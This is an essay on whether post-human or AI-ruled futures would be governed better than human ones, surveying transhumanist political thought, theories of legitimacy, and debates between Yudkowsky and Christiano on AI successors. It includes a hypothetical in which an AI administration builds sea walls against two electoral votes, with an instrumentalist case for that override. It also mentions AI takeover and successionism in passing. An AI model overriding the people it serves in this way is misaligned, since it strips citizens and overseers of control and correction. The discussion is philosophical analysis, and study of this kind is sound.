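# Would post-human futures be better or worse governed than human ones?

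## What is meant by a post-human future, and by governing well?

A post-human is a being that descends from humans or was built by them, and whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Writers have argued for about a century over whether humanity should bring such beings into existence. Much of the argument concerns the worth of post-human lives, but part of it is political. Unless post-humans had nothing left to disagree about, they would need some way of making binding decisions. The political question is whether they would do this more justly, freely and peacefully than a recognisably human society, meaning one whose inhabitants and rulers are much like people alive today, however advanced their tools.

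Many of the hopeful answers come from transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines it as a movement that affirms both the possibility and the desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason. In an earlier essay, Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, counts as posthuman any being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what a present human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

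- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in body and mind;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an understanding of music or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

A being needs only one of these capacities to count as post-human. A woman who stays fit for five hundred years but is otherwise unremarkable would qualify, and so would a mathematical genius with no empathy. The definition does not include honesty, restraint or fairness, so we can't infer from it how post-humans would treat one another or anyone else.

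Bostrom deliberately leaves the political question open. He sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels, from "It can't be done" to "We couldn't benefit". Worries about inequality, discrimination and conflict between humans and posthumans fall in the middle, under "It would be too bad for society". He sets these aside because he wants to show only that some posthuman lives would be very good for those who live them. His vignette of early enhancement still includes political prisoners, and its newly enhanced protagonist helps found a local chapter of an organisation that draws attention to their plight.

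### Who lives there, and who rules

Who will live in a post-human future and who will rule it are separate questions, though people who argue about such futures often confuse them. The inhabitants might be humans, humans with heavily enhanced bodies and brains, AI systems, or digital minds more generally (minds that run as software, and so could be copied, paused, inspected or edited). Any of these might rule, including over a population quite unlike themselves.

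A non-human-controlled future, in which AI systems or other non-humans make the final decisions, could have an entirely human population. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched such an arrangement in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". The sociologist James Hughes, a critic of the idea, describes it in *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010). An AI would work out what all humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then gradually steer the world in that direction while people went on leading human lives.

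Humans might also stay in charge of a world that machines have transformed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in *How AI Could Give Rise To Tyranny* that AI will concentrate power in a small elite unless people take steps to prevent it. Members of that elite would be ordinary humans, and their machines could be working as intended. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend, would not protect the public from makers who intend to rule.

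In a mixed population, post-humans might govern humans. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought, Bell and Taillandier recount how the British crystallographer J.D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that most people would redesign themselves and leave for space. Their descendants might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that the inhabitants never noticed.

| Who lives there | Who makes the final decisions | Example |
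|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans, through their own institutions | Present-day states with better tools |
| Humans | A few humans with obedient AI | The elite of Harari's warning |
| Humans | An AI system | Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition |
| Humans on Earth, post-humans in space | Post-humans | Bernal's "human zoo" |
| Humans, post-humans and digital minds | All of them, as fellow citizens | A democracy that gives rights to every person, human or not |
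| AI systems only | AI systems | A machine civilisation that has outlasted humanity |

An argument about one of these cases seldom carries over to another. A proof that AI systems would keep the peace among themselves would be good news for a machine civilisation, but it would not show how the keepers of Bernal's zoo would treat its inhabitants. How the rulers gain control also matters. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of society against the will of humans, but humans might also give up control willingly. The same rulers could end up in the same position either way.

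### Four yardsticks

The plainest test of a government is whether the people it rules are safe, fed and healthy, and whether their rights hold when someone powerful wants to ignore them. These results depend on what rulers want and fear as well as on their ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Sen's explanation is that politicians who face elections and newspapers have a reason to respond to the poor. Plato thought democracy would produce bad results because it gives office to experts in mass appeal, and he wanted philosophers to rule instead. People who hope for government by wiser post-humans largely want Plato's solution, with post-humans as better philosophers.

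Freedom and equal standing need to be measured separately from welfare, because well-fed people can still have masters. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes an ideal of relationships that are not structured by differences of rank, power or status. Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, argues that such relationships require an equal distribution of political power, because whoever has superior force usually also decides who gets the other kinds of power. A related complaint is domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

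Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, as distinct from the power to rule or the skill to rule well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes how Philip Pettit distinguishes it from justice. For Pettit, a state is just if the order it imposes promotes the freedom of all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so it can be one without the other. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in the authority of their rulers. A machine that could persuade any population to believe in its authority would be fully legitimate in Weber's sense, but might have no legitimacy in Pettit's.

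The capacity for correction is a society's ability to discover its mistakes and undo them, including the mistake of having trusted its present rulers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher John Dewey thought that even experts who know best how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems lie and to correct their biases. It is unclear whether post-human experts would need this help. They might detect distress without asking, but they would still miss a bias that they all shared. The extreme failure of correction is lock-in, in which an institution or set of values becomes nearly impossible to change for a very long time. Correction deserves separate treatment from results because a government can do well for fifty years and have no means of recovery when it stops doing well, even though people care about mending mistakes mostly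 because mistakes hurt.

### A case that divides the philosophers

Instrumentalism is the view that a form of government is justified by its results. Proceduralism is the view that how decisions are made and who makes them also matter in themselves. The difference is clearest when a fair vote leads to a very bad result. Fabienne Peter, a philosopher who works on legitimacy, asks what to think of an elected government that fails to protect its population from threats related to climate change.

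Suppose that voters in a low-lying country reject a programme of sea walls in two fair elections, but an AI administration builds the walls anyway. When a storm comes, the walls save a hundred thousand people from drowning. After accounting for any resentment and bad precedent, a pure instrumentalist concludes that the AI governed the country better than the voters would have. Richard Arneson's argument, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this view. He argues that only the protection of people's interests or rights can justify exercising power over them, so no way of sharing power is justified in itself. A proceduralist can be glad of the walls and still hold that the administration wronged the voters. A person has a right to make some bad decisions about her own life, and proceduralists think a people has a similar right, within limits, over its shared affairs.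 The main question is where those limits lie, because the storm would also have drowned children and citizens who had voted for the walls, and it is hard to describe their deaths as self-government.

Few theorists deny that results matter, and several combine the two views. David Estlund holds that democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance and are the most reliable of the systems that all reasonable citizens could accept. Peter's own theory is also a hybrid. Others, such as Matthias Brinkmann, apply instrumentalism to the right to rule itself. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts his theory with accounts based on consent or democratic procedure. Under Joseph Raz's similar "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate if its subjects act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own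 judgement. On its face, that test would give a competent enough AI a right to rule simply because its judgement was correct more often.

This disagreement matters more when the would-be rulers are post-human. Human experts are often wrong and disagree with one another, so a people that insists on deciding for itself may give up little by it. The more competent the would-be rulers are compared with the people, the more the people give up by insisting.

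### A century of post-human politics

The idea that better creatures would have better politics took its modern form in Britain after the First World War. J.B.S. Haldane, a geneticist and a socialist, wrote in 1924 that the problem of politics had always been to find institutions that suited human nature. He thought selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as institutions can be changed. Bell and Taillandier see this idea as central to both his politics and Bernal's. The two men wanted a world government under scientific direction, and Bernal, a Marxist who took the Soviet Union as a model, expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. Their longer-term forecasts leave little room for the individual citizen. Haldane imagined colonists on Venus, forty million years from now, who form a telepathic super-organism and do not regard the individual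 as an end in itself. Bernal imagined brains wired together into a near-immortal "multiple individual". Such futures are hard to judge by the standard of equal standing, because they contain hardly any separate people. The philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon drew on both men in the 1930s, when he described many future human species living across the solar system over vast spans of time.

Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, shared their interest in eugenics but rejected their socialism. As the first Director-General of UNESCO, he hoped that education, science and mass communication would create a single world culture that might later support political unity. He opposed Soviet planning and did not question the legitimacy of British colonial rule. In all three writers' work, eugenics is a political matter because somebody has to decide whose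 children would improve the species. Haldane wanted to prevent the birth of what he called the "inevitably inefficient one per cent", a group with no evident say in the decision.

By the 1970s the hopes had moved from biology to computers. In his 1973 manifesto *UpWingers*, the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, argued that left and right were both resigned to the human predicament, and that a new politics should point "up", toward overcoming it. Computer networks would let everybody take part in decisions at once, and government as an institution would disappear. He also proposed a World Child Center under the United Nations to raise the "quality" of newborn life, and dismissed as primitive the idea that individuals should make their own reproductive decisions. It is unclear how a world without government would run such a centre. In *Up/Down Politics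 and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas (2025), an avowed opponent of this tradition, objects that its followers treat technology as a way out of political and ethical dispute. He argues that the dispute returns as soon as anyone calls a change an enhancement, because that is already a value judgement.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, in which he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs, and discussed moving human minds into computers. The same year Max More and Tom W. Bell, then students in California, started the magazine *Extropy*. Most of the "extropians" around it wanted private police, private defence and private money in place of the state, and hoped to try this on the high seas, in cyberspace or in outer space. More valued democracy only as a means, and Hughes quotes him as writing in 2004 that "Democratic arrangements have no intrinsic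 value". But Hughes (2002) had already reported in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* that More was moving away from libertarianism and toward preventive government policies because of the prospect of catastrophes from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI.

Bostrom took the same dangers as a reason for more central power. He coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation. Such an agency could suppress wars and arms races, and stop competition from pushing human evolution in a direction people would regret. But the definition covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, which would score very differently on freedom, legitimacy and correction.

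Hughes gave the movement a social-democratic wing. *Citizen Cyborg* (Hughes 2004) argued that the new technologies can radically improve life if people control them democratically. Hughes called this position "democratic transhumanism", and later told IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, that its adherents now preferred "technoprogressive". In 2005 and 2007 the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and others had founded in 1998, asked its members whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political orders. According to Hughes, a third were unwilling to say they were. The newest group is the successionists, who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI or post-human beings as the leading agents of civilisation.

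The visions of world order in this history are incompatible. Haldane and the extropians both saw inherited human nature as something to outgrow, but Haldane expected a world state to follow, while most extropians expected no state at all. This shows that a belief in post-human improvement implies very little about post-human government. Bell and Taillandier chose their authors partly to show this variety, and mainly from among influential British and American men, so we can't infer from their history how common each view was.

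They also find that most transhumanists, despite their disagreements, have held that re-engineering human beings does more good than designing better institutions. Socialists and liberals alike gave a scientific or economic elite the task of choosing humanity's priorities, and the distant goal was usually a world without politics as we know it. Hughes does not share that goal. He expects unenhanced people to feel threatened by post-humans and to outnumber them heavily, and he wants a strong liberal democratic state to protect the post-human minority from persecution.

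## By whose standards could the two be compared, and how much can be foreseen?

A fair comparison between human and post-human government needs a standard that does not decide the result in advance. Judging a society by how well it suits people like those alive today would probably favour humans, while judging it by how much use it makes of enormous intelligence would probably favour post-humans. The comparison also needs facts about post-humans, and there are no known post-humans to observe.

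### A standard for anyone who is ruled

Some philosophers doubt that humans and post-humans could share a standard at all. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar defends species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. He argues that humans should promote what they value, and that radical enhancement would produce beings for whom much of it no longer has any value. Humans therefore have a strong reason to stay human, even if post-humans would enjoy their own lives very much. By the same reasoning, a post-human might have no reason to want a human life or a human constitution.

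One reply is that human values already include some openness to changing them. People often become parents or convert to a religion expecting to want different things afterwards. This weakens Agar's case against enhancement, though there is still a reason to proceed in small steps. But a government could treat post-humans well or badly whether or not humans had a good reason to become them. Species-relativism does raise doubts about which goods that government should protect.

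The secret ballot protects people from a landlord or party boss who might punish them for voting the wrong way. It works only because humans can't read one another's minds. Beings who could would get no protection from a curtain around the voting booth, but they would still need some way to vote without being punished for it. The political philosopher John Rawls hoped to list "primary goods" that humans want whatever else they want, including liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. A digital mind might care about computing time instead of income, but if it has plans of its own, it too will want the freedom and the means to pursue them.

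This suggests a test that could apply to any society of agents, which is whether its members endorse their government on reflection and can contest it. They endorse it on reflection if they still accept it after learning how it works and what the alternatives are. They can contest it if they can object, get a hearing and sometimes win, without being ruined for trying. A post-human society that had abolished privacy could pass this test if its members accepted the change and could reverse it.

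The weakness of judging by endorsement is that someone might manufacture it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that future people could engineer their own and their offspring's preferences so that they would be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A ruler could do the same to its subjects. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power should not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. This would exclude a government that edits its critics until they agree. The rule is harder to apply to digital minds designed from the beginning, because every preference they have comes from a designer. If a ruler alters an existing mind, an investigator could at least ask a copy saved before the alteration, but a mind built to be contented has no earlier copy.

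The test also has to cover everyone a government rules, because a post-human government might satisfy all its post-human citizens and still fail the humans who live under it.

### Would justice still have work to do?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that justice is useful only under certain conditions, which Rawls later called the circumstances of justice. Rules about property would be pointless if everyone had more than they could use, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. At the other extreme, people starving after a shipwreck will ignore the rules. Justice is therefore useful when scarcity is moderate and generosity is limited. Hume and Rawls both add that power must be roughly equal, so that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else.

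Scarcity would probably continue in a post-human future. Advanced technology could make food, housing and medicine almost free, but energy and matter would remain finite, and a population of digital minds could copy itself until it had used up any surplus. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the first period of settlement beyond the Earth will involve capturing essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us. Giving ownership to whoever arrives first may leave these resources in very few hands, while giving an equal share to everyone alive at the time may put much of them in the hands of people who waste them or use them for harm. Post-humans could therefore face the largest question of distribution in history even if their basic needs were met. Some goods would also stay scarce because they can't be shared, such as the final say over a decision when two rivals both want it.

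Limited generosity might not survive, because designers could make minds that care about others as much as about themselves. Such minds could do without rules of property, as Hume would conclude, but only if they agreed about what is good. Suppose two perfectly unselfish beings control one star system. One wants to fill it with flourishing lives, and the other wants to keep it as a nature reserve. They still need a way to decide. Rawls allowed for this by counting differences of belief among the circumstances of justice, alongside conflicts of interest.

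Rough equality of power is the condition most likely to fail, at least between post-humans and humans. Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but strictly speaking would owe them no justice. He also observed that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to think they were in that position towards the native inhabitants, and that this led them to abandon the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

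What post-humans would owe to much less powerful humans depends on what justice is. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage, a bargain between parties who could otherwise hurt or help one another, from justice as impartiality, a set of rules that everyone could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining strength. Under mutual advantage, post-humans would owe powerless humans nothing beyond kindness. But infants and severely disabled people have little bargaining strength either, and most of us believe that they can be treated unjustly. Impartiality is therefore the more credible account, and under it humans would keep their claims against much stronger beings. They would lose the usual means of enforcing those claims, however, so there would be less reason to expect just treatment.

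### A well-governed world can still be a poor one

The political quality of a future, meaning how well its inhabitants are governed, is only part of how good that future is. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with an example they call "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. It is hard to imagine a better-governed world, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could miss most of the value that was within reach.

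They measure value with gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. A "mostly-great" future achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, which they define as an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Common-sense utopia could fall below half for reasons that its inhabitants might never notice. It might be far too small. On views that add up wellbeing without limit, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in twenty billion of the possible value. It might also ban the most valuable experiences because people find them unnatural, or rest on a false idea of what makes a life go well.

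They add a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. With five factors, each factor averages one half, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one better than 999 out of a thousand is worth about 0.48. In this model, good government would be one factor among several, and a perfect score on it could not make up for a low score elsewhere.

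Some of the flaws on their list are political, however. For example, humans might own digital beings who are not unhappy but have no rights. If those beings are persons, this world is not well governed, because it has subjects who cannot contest anything. A world whose population is happy but too small does not have this problem.

Suppose, for the reverse case, that a single immortal ruler governs a quadrillion post-humans across thousands of star systems. It likes them to thrive, and they have long lives full of friendship, music and discovery. Nobody may question its decisions, and it can delete anyone who organises against it, though it hasn't needed to for ten thousand years. If the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, this empire is worth at least ten thousand times as much as common-sense utopia, since it has ten thousand times as many people living equally good lives.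 By the standards of freedom, legitimacy and correction, it is a tyranny. Someone who calculates value by multiplying factors, including autonomy, will think the empire nearly worthless. Its value compared with common-sense utopia therefore depends on the theory of value, but its government is tyrannical whichever theory is used.

Many arguments about replacing humanity concern total value. A proof that digital minds could be happier or far more numerous than humans would not show whether they would be free. Someone could also accept that post-humans would govern themselves badly and still prefer their future because of everything else it contained.

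### Can anyone assess post-humans before they exist?

The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, thinks that the facts needed to assess post-humans are not yet available. He describes a double bind, which he calls the posthuman impasse. People whose technology might produce post-humans ought to consider in advance what those beings would be like. But post-humans might differ from us so much that we could not assess them fairly, and ignoring them for that reason would be irresponsible. The problem also affects political standards. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) argued that radically non-human beings could not be evaluated by principles such as personal autonomy or liberal freedom. An autonomous person must at least experience herself as someone whose life can go better or worse, and a swarm of linked processors might have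 experiences without having a self of that kind.

Roden defines the post-human by its independence from what he calls the "Wide Human", a network of biological humans and the languages, tools, animals and institutions that they depend on and that depend on them, from toothbrushes to air-carrier groups. A descendant of this network becomes post-human when technical change allows it to function and reproduce outside the network, a break Roden calls a disconnection. Its own descendants are also post-human. Because the definition doesn't depend on capacities, Bostrom's woman who stays fit for five hundred years would not be post-human as long as she still relied on human shops and hospitals.

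The definition leaves open what the disconnected beings are like, and Roden thinks nobody could work it out from present technology. He expects disconnection to be an emergent event that observers can understand only by letting the process run. He gives the example of the nineteenth-century logic of Boole and Frege, which later shaped programming languages. No forecaster of the time could have predicted the industrial effects of such abstract work. Once a disconnection had happened, people could study the result and predict similar cases. Roden concludes that anyone with an interest in assessing post-humans has an interest in helping to make them, or in becoming one.

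He considers the objection that caution forbids trying to create post-humans. A precautionary rule strict enough to ban every technology with uncertain long-term effects would also ban almost any decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A milder rule would require evidence of harm, but he argues that this evidence appears only when a technology is already close to producing a disconnection. He concludes that trying to create post-humans is compatible with reasonable caution.

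That inference is weak when the question is political. A society tries a new government in the hope of replacing it if it turns out badly. Post-humans in Roden's sense can by definition carry on without the human network, so the people who assessed them might be unable to act on the assessment. Roden does say that disconnection could come slowly and remain partial, with some beings able to think and communicate in both human and post-human ways. Such cases would let humans learn while they could still respond. His argument therefore supports gradual experiments much more strongly than a sudden leap.

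He also does not claim that post-humans must be incomprehensible. He rejects the idea of a human essence, and with it the idea of a fixed limit on what humans could ever understand. His argument about prediction applies only to beings that have left the network. AI systems that run in human-owned data centres and enhanced people who hold office in ordinary states are still inside it, and researchers can study them before any disconnection.

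### Why ignorance does not make the odds even

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them, so its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If nobody can see what post-human government would be like, one might use the principle to call the chance that it is better than human government fifty-fifty, but a different division could give a different answer.

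If every outcome is treated as equally likely, the probability that post-humans would govern better than humans depends on how the outcomes are divided, even when the evidence stays the same. It is one half if the outcomes are "better" and "not better", and one third if they are "better", "about the same" and "worse". If post-humans could instead do better or worse than humans on each of four yardsticks (results, freedom, legitimacy and correction), there are sixteen combinations. Only one is better on every yardstick, so its probability is one in sixteen. Five are better on at least three yardsticks, which gives about 31 per cent.

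The problem gets worse with quantities. Suppose we know only that a post-human ruler's reign will last between one and a hundred years. If every length is equally likely, the chance that it lasts more than fifty years is about one half. But we could describe the same ignorance by the number of reigns per century, which also lies between one and a hundred. A reign longer than fifty years means fewer than two per century, and if every rate is equally likely, the chance of that is about 1 per cent. Both descriptions are natural, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published well-known puzzles of this kind in 1889.

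Even odds are reasonable for a coin because we know its two sides are physically alike, but we know of no such symmetry between good and bad post-human governments. When we know so little, it is more honest to leave the probability vague and look for considerations that would raise or lower it. Pessimists who argue that "there are far more ways for a future to go wrong than to go right" are also counting possibilities, and their count supports a prediction only if we have some idea how likely each possibility is.

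### Is everything worthwhile a human inheritance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known pessimistic argument in *Value is Fragile*. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) He supports the claim by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, would live in a permanent illusion. A mind that cared about real discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with knowledge that nobody was there to enjoy.

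Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not get bored as humans do, because human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution. An agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to explore for a while, since it might find a better method, and then to repeat the best method it has found. Most possible minds would not also want novelty for its own sake.

He does not object to strange descendants. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of beings with unimaginable pleasures and incomprehensible projects. But he rejects the belief that such a future would arrive by itself once humans gave up control. Telling improvement from mere change requires a criterion of improvement, and in his view the only physical record of our criterion is in human brains.

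Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a more hopeful possibility in 2018. He thought that some unaligned AIs (those not trying to do what humans want) would be "good successors", meaning that he would prefer handing them control of the world to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. In his deliberately impractical example, humans simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation, test whether that civilisation is kind, and then give it control of the real world. He argued that if we would want aliens in our position to show us this goodwill, the golden rule gives us a reason to show it to them. His guess, held very loosely, was that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover a quarter of the expected value lost by failing at alignment. He thought that further reflection could move the figure to zero or above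 90 per cent.

Christiano did not recommend that humans hand over control. He wrote that people imagine AI systems as children when it would be just as accurate to imagine them as corporations, and he pictured an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also distinguished whether an AI can suffer from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants, which compassionate people may confuse. A company could build a system that was very good at seeming to deserve sympathy. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would have strongly preferred an aligned one, because it would leave humanity time to work out what it wants.

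The two men therefore agree that intelligence does not by itself produce goodness. They differ over how much of what we value depends on the details of human history. Christiano suspects that a civilisation that evolved on a somewhat different planet would be about as worthwhile as ours. Yudkowsky's claim, taken literally, almost rules this out, because such a civilisation would have inherited nothing from human morals. Nobody has a second civilisation to examine, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about what evolution tends to produce.

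Another difficulty for the pessimist is that engineers do not pick minds at random. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), suspects that much of the pessimism comes from the stereotype of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and from an assumption that unaligned AIs would have alien or random preferences. Yudkowsky's appeal to the "vast majority" of possible goal-seeking minds is open to this criticism. Most possible minds may have no objection to repetition, but the ones that matter are those that people are likely to build. If developers train AIs on human writing and human approval, their goals might resemble ours in many ways, although Yudkowsky warns about exactly the case where they resemble ours but lack one important value.

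The fragility argument matters less for government than it first appears to. A universe of paperclips run by one unconscious machine would be worthless, but it would not be badly governed, since it would contain nobody to govern. Any humans the machine killed on the way would have suffered the worst possible rule, but that is an objection to the takeover rather than to what followed. In a future with many different minds, one value might also protect the rest. Beings who never tired of repetition but firmly respected other people's choices would leave everyone else free to seek novelty. Christiano's imaginary test involves a similar value, because a civilisation passes it by being willing to give power to strangers. Nobody knows whether respect for others is itself easily lost when designers get other values slightly wrong.

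### What can still be worked out

Some political reasoning depends very little on what kind of mind rules. Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine should hold for any ruler, of any species, that wants to keep power and could lose it by letting people starve. The same reasoning gives cause to worry about a ruler that no one can remove and that doesn't need its subjects' work, taxes or military service, because it lacks several of the ordinary reasons to treat them well. It might still treat them well out of kindness, but they would then depend on that kindness.

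If many post-human groups compete, the ones that remain after a long time will be those that were good at surviving and spreading, whatever their founders intended. Whether this selection favours good government depends on whether well-governed groups are better at surviving and spreading.

The rules of an institution also have consequences that greater intelligence can't remove. Suppose three post-humans choose by majority vote among three projects, A, B and C. One prefers A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and the last prefers C to A and A to B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Post-humans with these preferences would have no majority winner, just as humans would have none, though they might persuade one another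 to change their rankings or agree to draw lots.

Arguments of this kind apply only to separate agents with their own aims, which could include AI systems, digital copies of human minds and most enhanced people. They would not apply to Haldane's telepathic super-organism on Venus, because it has no separate voters to disagree and no ruler who could lose office.

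## Would wiser and kinder minds govern better than humans?

The main argument for expecting post-humans to govern well is that human governments fail because of flaws in their rulers and voters, who start needless wars and ruin fisheries because they know too little, reason in their own favour, care about too few people, or enjoy power. Engineers might one day build minds in which these flaws are weaker, and under the same constitution such minds should make fewer of these mistakes than we do. The minds wouldn't have to be perfect for the argument to hold, but the character of rulers and citizens would have to affect results, and somebody would have to be able to improve that character without making something else worse.

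### Minds adapted to small groups

In *Unfit for the future*, a summary of their book, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue that human morality evolved for groups of at most about 150 people. We feel for individuals who are near us or like us, discount the distant future, and feel less responsible for a harm when many others helped cause it. These habits served small groups well enough. But billions of people now each add an imperceptible amount of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, most of the victims are foreigners or not yet born, and our natural feelings do little to stop us.

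Savulescu and Persson expect democracy to fail at this task, because a politician who proposes tough measures is unlikely to win a second term. They also argue that the jury theorem, a favourite argument for democracy, can count against it. Under the theorem, a large majority vote is almost certain to be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's accuracy to 49 per cent, the majority's falls to about 2 per cent. Real voters share newspapers and friends, so their errors are not independent and neither figure describes an actual election, but adding more voters still can't correct a bias that most of them share.

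The stakes are high because harming people is easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, observe that almost any driver could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, but someone who released a modified virus in the major airports could kill as many people as the programme saved, and much faster. As technology gives more people this kind of power, even a tiny proportion of malicious people becomes dangerous.

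Their remedy is "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They hope enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they deny that this would be a "magic bullet" and want to combine it with cultural and social measures. The designer of a new kind of mind could go further and build one that cares as much about a stranger's death in two hundred years as about a neighbour's death tomorrow.

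Savulescu and Persson admit that nobody has found a drug that reliably makes people more moral. Their candidates include oxytocin, which affects trust, and a class of antidepressants that changes how people respond to unfair offers. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, doubts that trust is relevant to the problem. His main objection is that if people are too flawed to govern themselves, they are also too flawed to design and supervise their own improvement. Savulescu and Persson acknowledge this difficulty, but think the danger is great enough that people must investigate moral enhancement anyway.

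One of Andersson's readers pointed out that his objection, taken strictly, would also rule out schools, since flawed adults run those too. People can often recognise a fault they can't overcome, as when a man who knows he drinks too much hands his car keys to a friend before a party. But the objection has more force against a change that would alter the judgement people need to notice that it has gone wrong. People can regret their schooling and teach their children differently, but they might see nothing to regret if their designers had made them too trusting.

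More altruism might not make politics safer either. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, an article in *Bioethics*, argues that enhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious people and increase it from others. For example, a terrorist who regards humanity as a plague on other species would probably not become less dangerous by caring more about them. Another of Andersson's readers described how India tends to treat climate change as a matter of colonial injustice, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem. If both became more morally sensitive, each might be less willing to compromise.

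### Subjects without a voice

Character matters most when the victims of a policy can't vote, complain or fight back. People slaughter more than eighty billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine doesn't apply to these animals, because politicians don't need their votes. A democracy could serve every human voter well and do nothing for farmed animals. The European Union did ban barren battery cages, with full effect from 2012, after long campaigns by people who had nothing to gain. But reforms like this depend on how much voters care, and *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* lists poor care for non-human animals and future people among the faults of our moral psychology, along with nepotism and xenophobia.

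This is the best evidence for the argument from character. If animals get only as much protection as the powerful are willing to give them, kinder rulers would help them in a way that better elections would not. The example also shows the danger, since humans under much more powerful post-humans might be in the hens' position. They would gain a great deal if the designers had made those rulers kind, but would have little protection if not.

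Critical posthumanism, a movement in the humanities, also objects that politics serves only humans, but it is mostly about how people should think and live now, not about future beings. The French philosopher Bruno Latour, a major influence on the movement, proposed a "Parliament of Things" in 1991, in which people speaking for the ozone hole or the polar weather would sit alongside people speaking for a chemical company and its workers. Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), argues that the supposedly universal "Man" of European humanism was a healthy white European male. She wants equality to rest on the life all species share.

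None of this requires a new kind of mind. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two human guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Such schemes still depend on the guardians' honesty, because a river can't dismiss a guardian who misrepresents it. Braidotti's history also gives reason to be wary of putting superior minds in charge, since colonial governors and patriarchs often justified their rule by claiming to be more rational than their subjects. Even when such a claim is true, it doesn't guarantee good treatment, as humans are more rational than hens and used that advantage to invent the battery cage.

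### Does intelligence bring good aims with it?

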